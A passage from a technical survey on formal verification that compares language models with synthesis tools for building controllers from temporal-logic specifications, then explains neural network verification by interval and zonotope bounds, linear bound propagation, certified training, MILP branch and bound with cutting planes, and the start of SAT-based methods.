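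An earlier experiment reached the opposite conclusion. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) gave OpenAI's older GPT-5 one attempt at each of 433 realizable SYNTCOMP specifications, with medium reasoning and no feedback. GPT-5 solved 229. ltlsynt produced solutions for 396, at an average of 4.6 seconds each, against 107 seconds for GPT-5. *Natural Synthesis* lists the GPT-5 result as 229 out of 1,586, which greatly understates its success rate because Egolf and colleagues never tried the other 1,153.

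The output format also explains part of the difference. When Egolf and colleagues asked GPT-5 for a circuit gate by gate, it solved 150 specifications, and 145 of its answers contained syntax errors. It solved the 229 specifications using a higher-level format, the input language of nuXmv, where only 51 answers had syntax errors.

### How fair is the comparison?

SemML 2.0 produced 1,375 circuits or environment strategies in its standard mode and 1,392 in a fast mode that makes larger circuits. GPT-5.5 also solved 1,392 specifications at its first attempt. After two rounds of feedback, its lead is 75 to 92 specifications, depending on the SemML mode, down from 170. The comparison is rough because the time limits and machines differed and the benchmark sets differ by one specification. The ltlsynt baseline also predates the faster treatment of obligations that Duret-Lutz and colleagues have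 since added to Spot.

It is hard to give synthesis tools and language models equal computing resources. The competition allows a tool 60 minutes and 160 gigabytes of memory on ordinary processors, while the language models run on their providers' specialised hardware. Schmitt and colleagues report about 4 minutes for one GPT-5.5 call on a challenging specification and about 11 million reasoning tokens for one pass over the whole set. They give no price, but Egolf and colleagues paid about $40 for their 433 GPT-5 queries, or 9 cents each. That cost is trivial for someone who needs one controller. It matters more when another program runs synthesis thousands of times, and a tool that answers in under a second is then far more practical.

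The benchmarks have been public for years, so the models may have seen these specifications, or papers about them, during training. Removing the names doesn't rule this out. But if GPT-5.5 had mainly reproduced memorised solutions, turning off its reasoning should have reduced its performance much less. It may still have learned from public sources how to approach each family of problems, and only tests on new specifications could show how much that helped.

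The best evidence for language models comes from 57 specifications whose size parameters Schmitt and colleagues set to the largest values in the competition. ltlsynt and SemML each solved 19 of these, while Gemini averaged 38 and GPT-5.5 averaged 41. One family asks for a detector that signals once all n clients have finished. An automaton that lists its states explicitly needs one for every possible set of finished clients, or about 134 million states for 27 clients. In Verilog, the same controller is a 27-bit register and a few lines of code. Language models can write this code directly without constructing the automaton, which probably explains much of their advantage on large instances.

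### Buying search and checking separately

The language model only generates a candidate circuit, and nuXmv checks whether it meets the specification, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the language model being reliable. A bad candidate wastes time, but it can't be reported as proved unless something is wrong in the checking. nuXmv also checks environment strategies, so a mistaken claim that a specification is unrealizable is rejected in the same way.

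Anyone relying on the check has to trust the specification, the translation of the Verilog into a form that nuXmv accepts, and nuXmv itself. The way the check is set up can also hide mistakes. Egolf and colleagues had to make nuXmv reject state machines that get stuck, because a machine with no infinite runs trivially satisfies every LTL formula. They separately tested that each machine had only one possible response to each input.

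Users can therefore choose a search method purely for its speed and success rate, and replace it when a better one appears, without trusting the new one. Care and money should go into the checker and the specification. It still makes sense to start with ltlsynt or SemML, which solve most of the benchmarks in seconds, and to try a language model when they time out. Unlike a complete synthesis tool, a language model that fails gives no information about whether a controller exists.

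Checking a circuit is much easier than synthesising one in theory, since it needs only polynomial memory, but it can still time out. In the tests by Egolf and colleagues, nuXmv ran out of time on 42 of the 396 solutions from ltlsynt and on 41 of the candidates from GPT-5. An unchecked circuit from ltlsynt is still correct if ltlsynt has no bugs, but one from a language model has no guarantee. Timeouts also left many of the specifications in *Natural Synthesis* unresolved, so the models may have found more correct circuits than the totals include.

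The guarantee is also weaker when the checker can test only part of the claim. Schmitt and colleagues asked the models for single designs that work for any number of clients. No algorithm can decide this problem in general, so nuXmv checked only particular numbers of clients, up to the largest in the competition. About 35 of 57 designs passed at the first attempt, but passing does not prove that a design works for larger numbers of clients.

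If a model writes the specification, a circuit can also pass the check without doing what was intended. In another test, Gemini translated plain-English descriptions of the 57 large specifications into temporal logic and then wrote circuits for them. On average, nuXmv proved 33.7 circuits correct against Gemini's own formulas, which nobody had confirmed were right. Only 25.7 of those also passed against the researchers' original formulas. Ambiguous English or a check that timed out may explain some of the other 8.

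## Bounding a network's outputs by abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation is the fastest way to prove properties of a trained neural network with real-valued inputs. It takes milliseconds on a small network, so it makes sense to try it before any exact method.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) sets out the proof in three steps. The verifier encloses the allowed inputs in a simple shape, such as a box, pushes the shape through the network layer by layer, and checks the property on the shape that comes out. The method is sound because the shape after each layer must contain the layer's output for every point in the shape before it.

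### Intervals

The simplest shape gives each neuron a lower bound l and an upper bound u. If a neuron computes z = w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b, then z is largest when each input with a positive weight is at its upper bound and each input with a negative weight is at its lower bound. Swapping the bounds gives the smallest value. ReLU then turns the interval [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. This method is called interval bound propagation.

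In the two-neuron network, z1 and z2 both range from −2 to 2, so each ReLU gives a value from 0 to 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This doesn't prove that y ≤ 2.5, so the answer is "unknown". For y to reach 4, z1 and z2 would both have to equal 2, which would require x1 = 2, a value outside the allowed range. The bound still includes 4 because the intervals don't represent the fact that z1 and z2 depend on the same inputs.

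### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope keeps part of that record. It consists of a centre c and a matrix G, and it contains every point

c + Gε, with each entry of ε between −1 and 1.

The columns of G, called generators, are the directions in which a point can move away from the centre, and neurons that share a generator move together. A layer's weights W and biases b map the centre c to Wc + b and the generators G to WG, with no loss of precision. A neuron's bounds are its centre value plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in its row of G.

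An unstable ReLU does lose precision, because its graph has a bend. The verifier replaces it with

λz + μ + μ·ε_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

This is a sloping strip that contains the whole graph of the ReLU between l and u. The new generator ε_new covers the strip's width.

For the small network, x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2, so z1 = ε1 + ε2 and z2 = ε1 − ε2. With l = −2 and u = 2, both λ and μ are ½. Adding the two enclosed ReLUs gives

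y = 1 + ε1 + ½ε3 + ½ε4.

The ε2 terms cancel, which cannot happen with intervals, and the result is −1 ≤ y ≤ 3. Compared with intervals, the upper bound improves from 4 to 3, but the lower bound worsens from 0 to −1 because the strip extends below zero. A tool can run both methods and keep the better bound on each side.

Star sets remove the impossible part of the strip. Like a zonotope, a star set has a centre and a list of directions, but it also has linear constraints on how far a point can move along them. Layers without an activation function change only the centre and the directions. For an unstable ReLU, the verifier adds a new variable for the output and requires it to be at least 0, at least z, and no higher than the top of the strip. Finding a bound then requires solving a linear program, which is much slower than adding up a row. On the small network this gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 3. ImageStars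 are a version of star sets for convolutional networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe how the verifier nnenum switches between zonotopes and ImageStars depending on how hard the subproblem is.

### Linear bounds

Another way to keep track of dependencies is to bound each neuron between two linear functions. Computing with general polyhedra goes back to Cousot and Halbwachs in 1978, but the number of constraints can become unmanageable. DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2019, limits that number. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains that DeepPoly stores one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each neuron in terms of earlier neurons, plus two constant bounds. CROWN, the method behind α,β-CROWN, uses the same kind of bounds.

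For an unstable ReLU, the bounds are

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with λ anywhere from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through its bend. To bound an output, the verifier works backwards from it. It replaces each ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the ReLU's coefficient, and then replaces each z with its formula in terms of the previous layer. It repeats these steps until only the inputs remain, then computes the bound from their ranges.

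In the small network, the upper line is z/2 + 1 for both neurons. So

y ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The lower bound depends on the slope λ. With slope 1 for both neurons, y ≥ z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which can be as low as −2. With slope 0, y ≥ 0, which is the true minimum. A common rule is to choose whichever slope encloses less area, but the areas are equal here, so the rule doesn't determine which slope to use.

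α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable parameters and improves them by gradient ascent. Sometimes the best slope is neither 0 nor 1. Suppose the property were that y is never less than x1. Slopes of ½ for both neurons give y ≥ z1/2 + z2/2 = x1, which proves it at once. With any combination of 0 and 1, the best lower bound on y − x1 is −1. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor or unfinished optimisation can make the bound looser but can't make it wrong, apart from rounding errors.

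Optimising the slopes doesn't improve the upper bound of 3, though. At the input (1, 0), both z1 and z2 are 1, and the upper line allows each ReLU to output 1.5. The triangle between the lines is already the smallest convex shape that encloses each neuron separately, so no other such shape can exclude these outputs. Proving y ≤ 2.5 requires considering the neurons together or splitting the problem into cases.

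### What the bounds cost and where they fail

The table compares the methods for a layer with h neurons and h inputs, where m is the number of generators so far and k is the layer's position in the network. The storage figures exclude the h² weights, and all figures are approximate.

| Method | Bounds on y (true range 0 to 2) | Numbers stored | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | 2h | 2h² |
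| Zonotope | −1 to 3 | hm | h²m |
| Star set | 0 to 3 | hm plus the constraints | h²m plus linear programs |
| Linear bounds, slope 1 | −2 to 3 | 2h² | 2kh³ |
| Linear bounds, optimised slopes | 0 to 3 | 2h² plus the slopes | 2kh³ at every optimisation step |

Linear bounds take more computation in later layers because the verifier has to go back through all the earlier layers to bound each neuron. With 1,000 neurons per layer, bounding the tenth layer takes about 2 million multiplications with intervals and about 20 billion with linear bounds. A graphics processor can do that many multiplications, but it may run out of memory. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a network with the 4-gigabyte layer mentioned earlier, checking 2,048 inputs at once took almost 27 gigabytes.

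All these bounds get looser with depth, and intervals loosen fastest. Suppose we remove the ReLUs from the small network and apply its weights repeatedly. Two layers turn (x1, x2) into (2·x1, 2·x2), so the true range is −2 to 2, but intervals give −4 to 4. After ten layers, the true range is −32 to 32, and intervals give −1,024 to 1,024. Zonotopes and linear bounds would be exact here because they lose precision only at unstable ReLUs, but those losses also grow from layer to layer. The gap between a ReLU and its upper line is at most 1 when z ranges from −2 to 2, and at most 10 when z ranges from −20 to 20. Loose bounds in one layer therefore produce larger gaps and more unstable neurons in the next.

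Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a related effect on digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer. They replaced some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with intervals, which moved the final bounds by up to 6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one. The bounds were still sound, but a property would have to hold by a very large margin to be proved with them.

Shrinking the input region tightens the bounds. On the quarter of the square where x1 and x2 are both at least 0, z1 is never negative, so only z2 needs an enclosure. Linear bounds then give y ≤ 2.5, which proves the property there. They also prove it on the other three quarters, so four fast passes establish the property for the whole square, which a single pass could not do.

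### Comparing two networks or two inputs

Engineers often quantise a network, storing its numbers with fewer bits so that it runs on a small device, and need to know how far this can move its outputs. In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) push one zonotope through the original network and another through the quantised one, then subtract the results to bound the difference. Their method encloses rounding and clamping (limiting values to the representable range) in a single step with one new generator. They also tried constrained zonotopes, which are closely related to star sets.

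The experiments used ten of the ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits. The rival method, a symbolic analysis from the tool QEBVerif, also tracks linear dependencies. The table gives the average width of the error bounds, so smaller is better.

| Input radius | Zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif's symbolic analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/256 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6/256 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
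| 13/256 | 175 | 112 | 74 |
| 26/256 | 1,108 | 706 | 435 |

Plain zonotopes took about 2 milliseconds on average, against 0.38 seconds for constrained zonotopes and 0.56 seconds for the symbolic analysis. But the plain zonotope bounds grew almost 500-fold while the radius grew less than ninefold. At radius 19/256, they were nearly identical for 6, 8 and 10 bits. Quantisation error should shrink as bits are added, so at that radius the bounds mainly reflect how loose the enclosures are. For small regions, plain zonotopes are a fast and useful check.

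Subtracting two separate zonotopes loses information because each one gets its own new generators. A differential zonotope avoids this by tracking the difference directly, layer by layer. If two identical copies of a network receive the same input, the tracked difference stays exactly zero, while subtraction introduces error at every unstable ReLU.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to compare one network's outputs on two nearby inputs. Unlike local robustness, global robustness covers every pair of nearby inputs in a region. No useful classifier can give the same answer for every such pair, because some pairs straddle a decision boundary. The property therefore applies only when the network is confident. In the symmetric version, two nearby inputs must get the same class if the network's confidence exceeds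 a threshold for both. The stricter asymmetric version requires this if the confidence exceeds the threshold for either one.

The encoding gives the two inputs one shared generator and a small private one each. For an input between 0 and 1 and a maximum difference of 0.1, the pair is

0.5 + 0.45ε1 + 0.05ε2 and 0.5 + 0.45ε1 + 0.05ε3.

Each expression covers the full range from 0 to 1, and the two differ by at most 0.1. If the bounds are too loose, the tool, TwoSafe, splits a generator in half and repeats the analysis.

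Earlier work on this property had handled networks with at most 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe proved the asymmetric version for a network with 500 ReLUs that recognises human activities from 561 sensor readings. With inputs scaled to between −1 and 1, a maximum difference of 0.001 and a confidence threshold of 60%, the proof took 1.4 seconds. An ACAS Xu network with only 300 ReLUs took almost two hours at a threshold of 70% and three minutes at 99%, even though the proof covered only part of the input space. The activity network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier, so the number of ReLUs alone is a poor guide to running time.

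The guarantee also covers very small changes. When Athavale and colleagues raised the maximum difference to 0.01 on the activity network, TwoSafe could prove the asymmetric property only at a threshold of 99%. It proved the symmetric property at 90% and found a real counterexample to it at 60%. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that VNN-LIB 2.0, a 2026 update of the standard query format, can express such questions about two runs of a network.

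### Training a network to suit loose bounds

If the network isn't final yet, its owner can use certified training to make quickly computed bounds tight enough. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Ordinary training penalises the network when the correct class scores too low. Certified training computes an interval for each score over all allowed changes to the input, then applies the penalty as if the correct class had the lowest score in its interval and every other class had the highest in its own. This pushes the weights towards values that keep the intervals narrow.

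Interval bounds have worked best for training networks, even though they are the loosest. Researchers think this is because tighter bounds make the training objective less smooth, so gradient descent optimises it less reliably.

Training on intervals alone makes a network less accurate, so current methods mix in adversarial training. This searches for a small change that fools the network and trains on the result. The combined objective is

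(1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × interval loss,

where α is often well below 0.1. Two methods from 2026 also train the network to imitate a "teacher", a copy of the same architecture that has had only adversarial training. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, matches the teacher's internal features. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, match its output probabilities.

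The standard test is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A radius of 2/255 allows every colour value to change by up to 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier also proves local robustness. In these tests, the verifier splits the problem into cases as well as computing bounds.

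| Training | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only (De Palma's teachers) | 88.2% | 1.2% | 78.2% | 0.0% |
| Intervals only | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| De Palma | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| Melis and colleagues | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |

The teachers' certified figures cover only the first 500 test images because verifying these networks is slow. At the smaller radius, De Palma's method loses about 7 percentage points of standard accuracy but raises the share of images with a proof from almost nothing to about 65%. At the larger radius, it loses about 23 points and raises the share from almost nothing to about 36%.

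The teachers have low certified accuracy, but they are not easy to fool. At 2/255, a strong set of attacks failed on 73% of images for De Palma's teacher and on 71% for the certified network. The teacher therefore resists known attacks slightly better, but the verifier can prove almost none of that resistance within its limit of ten minutes per image. At 8/255, the attacks failed on 36.7% of images for the network of Melis and colleagues, and the verifier proved robustness for 35.8%, so a better verifier could add less than one point. Any larger improvement has to come from training or a different architecture. SortNet, a specialised design that limits how much its output can change when its input changes, reaches a certified accuracy of 40.4% at this radius.

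Small differences between these methods mean little. De Palma's method certified 64.6% of images at 2/255 in his own experiments but only 59.8% when Melis and colleagues ran it with their teacher and settings. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, gave four older methods the same tuning budget and found that much of the reported progress had come from uneven tuning. At 8/255, they found only marginal gains since researchers first trained with intervals. They also note that researchers commonly tune on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, every method did worse.

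Larger and more varied images remain difficult. De Palma's networks averaged 28.6% standard accuracy and 14.1% certified accuracy on a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with a radius of only 1/255.

Someone who can choose how to train a network should decide on the radius first, since it largely determines how much accuracy is lost, and then compare several settings of α on separate data. The comparison doesn't need long verification runs. For one method on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image. This reduced the total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours, and the same settings were still best.

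## Exact verification by mixed-integer programming and branch and bound

Linear bounds could show only that the output y of the two-neuron network is at most 3, but the property requires y to be at most 2.5. To close this gap, a verifier has to use the fact that each ReLU is either on or off. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) does this by giving every unstable neuron a variable that must be 0 or 1. Many complete verifiers use the same idea, even when they no longer call a general MILP solver.

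### Encoding a ReLU

Let z be the input of an unstable neuron and r its output, and let l and u be valid lower and upper bounds on z, with l < 0 < u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe the verifier MIPVerify, which adds a binary variable a and four constraints:

r ≥ 0

r ≥ z

r ≤ u·a

r ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last constraint becomes r ≤ z, so r must equal z. If a = 0, the constraint r ≤ u·a becomes r ≤ 0, so r must be 0. A neuron whose sign is fixed over the whole input region needs no binary variable, because r is then always z or always 0.

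In the small network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, and the solver maximises y = r1 + r2. It first lets each binary a take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program with a maximum of 3. One solution that reaches this maximum has x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and both binaries at ¾, so each neuron has input 1 and output 1.5. A real ReLU can't do this, because it is either on or off. The relaxed constraints allow exactly the triangle that linear bounds use, so both methods give 3. When the binaries must be whole numbers, the maximum is 2 and the property holds.

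### Why the bounds l and u matter

The encoding is exact for any valid l and u, but the relaxation gets much weaker as these bounds loosen. If we used −10 and 10 in the small network, the relaxed maximum would rise from 3 to 11, and on a larger network the solver would have to split many more cases. Bounds that are too narrow are worse, because they exclude real inputs, so a bug in the bounds can produce a false proof. With u = 0.5 for both neurons, for example, the solver would report a maximum of 1.

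Tjeng and colleagues measured how the choice of bounds affects solving time on a classifier of handwritten digits. With bounds computed for the images within a small distance of each test image, the solver took 0.08 seconds and examined about 2 cases per image on average. It took 56 seconds and examined about 650 cases when they computed the bounds over all possible images.

Good bounds also take time to compute. MIPVerify starts with interval arithmetic and solves linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still undetermined. This cut total time per image from 7.8 to 3.5 seconds. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) reports that fast methods such as CROWN lead to more proofs when the time limit is short, while slower methods that optimise each neuron's bounds lead to more when it is longer.

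### Branch and bound by hand

A MILP solver uses branch and bound to get from the relaxed answer to the exact one. It computes a bound with the relaxation, and if the bound is too weak, it picks a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron off and one with it on.

| Case | Upper bound on y | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 3 | split on z1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 2 | proved |
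| z1 ≥ 0 | 3 | split on z2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2 | proved |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | 2 | proved |

If z1 ≤ 0, then r1 = 0 and y = r2, which is at most 2. If z1 ≥ 0, then r1 = z1, but the relaxation still allows r2 to reach z2/2 + 1. At the input (1, 1), z1 is 2 and z2 is 0, so the bound is 2 + 1 = 3, although the real r2 is 0. Splitting on z2 removes this error, because y is then either 2·x1 or x1 + x2, and neither can exceed 2.

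The search ends with three proved cases, or leaves, instead of the four in the full list, because the relaxation for z1 ≤ 0 was good enough without a split on z2. On a real network, one such early proof can remove millions of combinations.

### Splitting the inputs instead

A verifier can also split the ranges of the inputs, as in the earlier proof that applied linear bounds to four quarters of the square. Three pieces are enough if we split only the range of x1, into −1 to 0, 0 to 0.5, and 0.5 to 1. The bounds on y on these pieces are about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4.

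Splitting the input ranges works well when there are few inputs, as in the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. Halving every range once gives 32 boxes for those networks, but 2^3,072 for a small colour photograph with 3,072 input values. The verifier PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at once, according to the tool descriptions in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

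Input splitting has another weakness when a property holds with no margin. If the limit were exactly 2, the three leaves in the table above would still prove the property, but input splitting would never finish, because the box touching the corner (1, 1) would always have a bound slightly above 2, however small the box got.

### Unstable neurons determine the cost

In the worst case, the search has to visit all 2^n cases for n unstable ReLUs, or about a billion when n is 30. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) therefore gives the complexity of MIPVerify as exponential in n.

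Weights and stable neurons add far less solving time than unstable neurons, because they only add terms and equations to the linear programs. Tjeng and colleagues could verify properties of networks with over 100,000 ReLUs on a machine with 8 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory because most of those ReLUs were stable over the small regions they checked. But in a 2026 experiment described below, MIPVerify ran out of time on 20 of 100 images for a network with only 250 hidden neurons.

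A buyer can judge whether exact verification is feasible by running fast bound propagation on a few typical queries and counting the neurons that remain unstable. This count is only a guide, because the relaxation may prove many cases early.

### β-CROWN: replacing the linear programs

Early verifiers solved a linear program for every case, which is slow and hard to run on a graphics processor. Bound propagation is much faster, but it normally ignores the conditions that splitting adds, such as z1 ≤ 0.

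Suppose the property is that y is never less than x1, and the search has reached the case where both neurons are off. Here y = 0, so the verifier has to show that x1 ≤ 0. This holds because x1 is the average of z1 and z2, and neither is positive. But ordinary bound propagation uses only the input range, which allows x1 = 1. The verifier therefore can't prove this case, and it has no neurons left to split.

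Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this problem by adding each split condition to the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since z1 and z2 are at most 0 in this case, subtracting a non-negative multiple of either can't lower the total:

x1 ≤ x1 − β1·z1 − β2·z2

With both multipliers at ½, the right-hand side is 0, which proves the case. With both at ¼, it is x1/2, so the bound is 0.5, which is valid but too weak. The verifier improves the multipliers and the α-CROWN slopes together by gradient steps. Any non-negative multipliers give a sound bound, so the verifier can stop after a few steps.

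Wang and colleagues proved that the best multipliers and slopes give the same bound as the linear program, as long as the bounds on the intermediate neurons stay fixed. If β-CROWN also adjusts those intermediate bounds, it can give a tighter bound than the linear program.

Computing the bounds mostly involves multiplying matrices, so a graphics processor can bound many cases in a single pass, up to hundreds of thousands according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin. They also found that memory runs out during branch and bound mainly because of the slopes stored for each neuron, so splitting the weights across several processors helps less than one might expect.

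### Cutting planes

Faster bounds let a verifier work through more cases, while cutting planes reduce the number of cases it needs. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that every real on/off solution satisfies but some fractional solutions violate. For the small network, one such cut is

r1 + r2 ≤ x1 + 1.

The inequality holds in all four on/off cases. If both neurons are on, for example, it becomes 2·x1 ≤ x1 + 1, which is true because x1 is at most 1. The fractional solution with y = 3 violates it. With this one cut, the relaxed maximum falls to 2 and the proof needs no splitting.

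General MILP solvers are good at finding cuts, including ones that link neurons in distant layers. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses such cuts in GCP-CROWN. CPLEX, a commercial solver, searches for cuts on CPUs with its own branching turned off. Meanwhile, bound propagation splits cases on a GPU and gives each new cut a multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for split conditions. If CPLEX finds no cuts in time, the method reduces to β-CROWN.

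The table shows their results for 100 robustness properties of a small image classifier, with a limit of one hour each. A timeout counts as a full hour in the average.

| Method | Average time | Average number of cases | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program for each case (BaBSR) | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| MILP solver with α-CROWN bounds | 336 s | 8,523 | 3% |
| β-CROWN | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |
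| GCP-CROWN | 4 s | 2,581 | 0% |

β-CROWN spent about 0.6 milliseconds per case, against 2.3 seconds for the method based on linear programs. Much of that difference comes from hardware. GCP-CROWN used the same fast bounding as β-CROWN but needed about 80 times fewer cases, which shows how much the cuts contributed.

CPLEX becomes the bottleneck on large networks, where it may return no cuts before the time limit. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) introduced BICCOS, which derives cuts from cases the verifier has already proved. For example, if there is no counterexample with neurons 1 and 3 both off, BICCOS writes this learned conflict as the cut a1 + a3 ≥ 1, which excludes that combination throughout the search.

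Such a cut is useless in the rest of an ordinary search tree, because every other branch already differs from the proved case in at least one split. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut. In the small network, the leaf with z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 has a bound of 2, which still holds without the condition on z1. The shorter cut, a2 = 1, excludes every case with neuron 2 off. BICCOS also starts several shallow search trees with different splits, since a cut found in one is valid in all.

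BICCOS made modest gains over β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers with 14 to 32 million parameters. On CIFAR-100, at most 168 properties could hold. BICCOS proved 125 of them, and the other two solvers proved 119 each. On TinyImageNet, at most 157 could hold. BICCOS proved 140, β-CROWN 135 and GCP-CROWN 134.

The latest addition to α,β-CROWN is *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), which uses linear constraints from bound propagation to cut away parts of the input region that are already proved or irrelevant to a case. It also tightens the bounds on intermediate neurons and needs no external solver. For networks used to certify that a controlled system is stable, *Clip-and-Verify* reports reducing both problem size and running time by more than half.

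### When a commercial solver still wins

A MILP solver is still a good choice for small, fully connected networks. Zhang and colleagues note that three of the eight scored benchmark sets in VNN-COMP 2021 consisted of networks that such solvers could handle directly. On oval21, a harder set of 30 image-classification problems, they gave the commercial solver Gurobi tight bounds from α-CROWN. Gurobi then proved 15 properties, compared with 11 for the best competition entries. But on a set of larger residual networks, the same combination proved 46 properties, compared with 58 for α,β-CROWN.

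α,β-CROWN itself still switches to a MILP solver with α-CROWN bounds on smaller networks, as Ladner and colleagues describe, and needs a Gurobi licence for some benchmarks. A user who plans to rely on its competition results should check whether they came from a configuration that needs this licence.

General solvers can also handle optimisation problems that a yes-or-no verifier can't solve directly. MIPVerify, for example, can find the smallest input change that causes a misclassification. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) cites solver speedups of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s, from better algorithms and hardware combined. In the worst case, however, each unstable neuron doubles the work, so a thousandfold speedup allows only about ten more neurons to be handled in the same time.

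### SART: using fewer binary variables

Another way to help the solver is to remove some of the binary variables. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, start from the identity

ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2.

Whether the absolute value needs a binary variable depends on the direction of the optimisation. To minimise y in the small network, we need only the constraints r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z for each neuron. Minimising y pushes each r down to the real ReLU output, so the linear program gives the exact minimum of 0 without binaries. Our property requires maximising y, which still needs both binaries.

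When a verifier computes both a lower and an upper bound, a neuron in the last hidden layer generally needs a binary variable for only one of them, depending on the sign of its output weight. This halves the number of binaries in that layer, but earlier layers get no reduction. Xu and colleagues argue that no complete encoding could use fewer binaries unless P = NP. Assuming P ≠ NP rules out polynomial-time methods, but it doesn't obviously rule out an encoding with, say, 10% fewer binaries, which could still take exponential time.

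The LayerABS verifier extends the benefit to earlier layers by treating each one in turn as if it were the last. It computes tight bounds there and uses them in the layers that follow. The tests used six digit classifiers with 5 to 10 hidden layers of 50 to 200 neurons. The table shows how many of 100 images each method failed to decide within 2,000 seconds.

| Hidden layers × neurons | β-CROWN (GPU) | MIPVerify | LayerABS, standard encoding | LayerABS, SART encoding |
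|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 50 | 53 | 20 | 15 | 13 |
| 5 × 80 | 51 | 30 | 18 | 17 |
| 6 × 100 | 49 | 34 | 17 | 17 |
| 9 × 100 | 55 | 33 | 17 | 16 |
| 10 × 80 | 42 | 23 | 12 | 10 |
| 9 × 200 | 41 | 47 | 26 | 25 |

LayerABS reduced the average time by 34% to 58% compared with MIPVerify, and by 6% to 67% compared with β-CROWN. Switching LayerABS from the standard encoding to the new SART encoding reduced its average time by only 3% to 9%, and its timeouts across the six networks from 105 to 98. MIPVerify had 187 timeouts. Most of the improvement over MIPVerify therefore came from the rest of LayerABS, especially its layer-by-layer tightening of bounds.

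The comparison with β-CROWN is also less decisive than it looks. Xu and colleagues ran β-CROWN with default settings. For similarly small networks, Wang and colleagues had spent 80% of the time budget on tightening bounds with a MILP solver, and found that this helped. The tests also omitted GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, the two extensions designed to reduce branching. On the largest of the six networks, β-CROWN already had fewer timeouts than MIPVerify, and no network in the experiments was nearly as large as the image classifiers on which Zhou and colleagues tested BICCOS.

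Running β-CROWN on a GPU instead of a CPU changed the number of timeouts by at most one on each network. These queries apparently required splitting into so many cases that faster hardware made little difference. For a small network with many unstable neurons, it makes more sense to spend the time tightening bounds before branching.

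## Exact verification by SAT and SMT solving

Unlike plain branch and bound, a SAT solver that rules out a case records which splits made it impossible. This technique, conflict-driven clause learning, dates from the 1990s and is a large part of why SAT solvers can handle industrial problems. Several network verifiers now use it too.

### Learning from a failed guess

A SAT solver works on a list of clauses, each of which joins conditions with "or". It guesses a value for one variable and then looks for clauses in which all conditions but one are already false. The last condition must then be true, which may force further values. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with four clauses:

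v1 is false, or v2 is true

v1 is false, or v3 is true, or v5 is true

v2 is false, or v4 is true

v3 is false, or v4 is false

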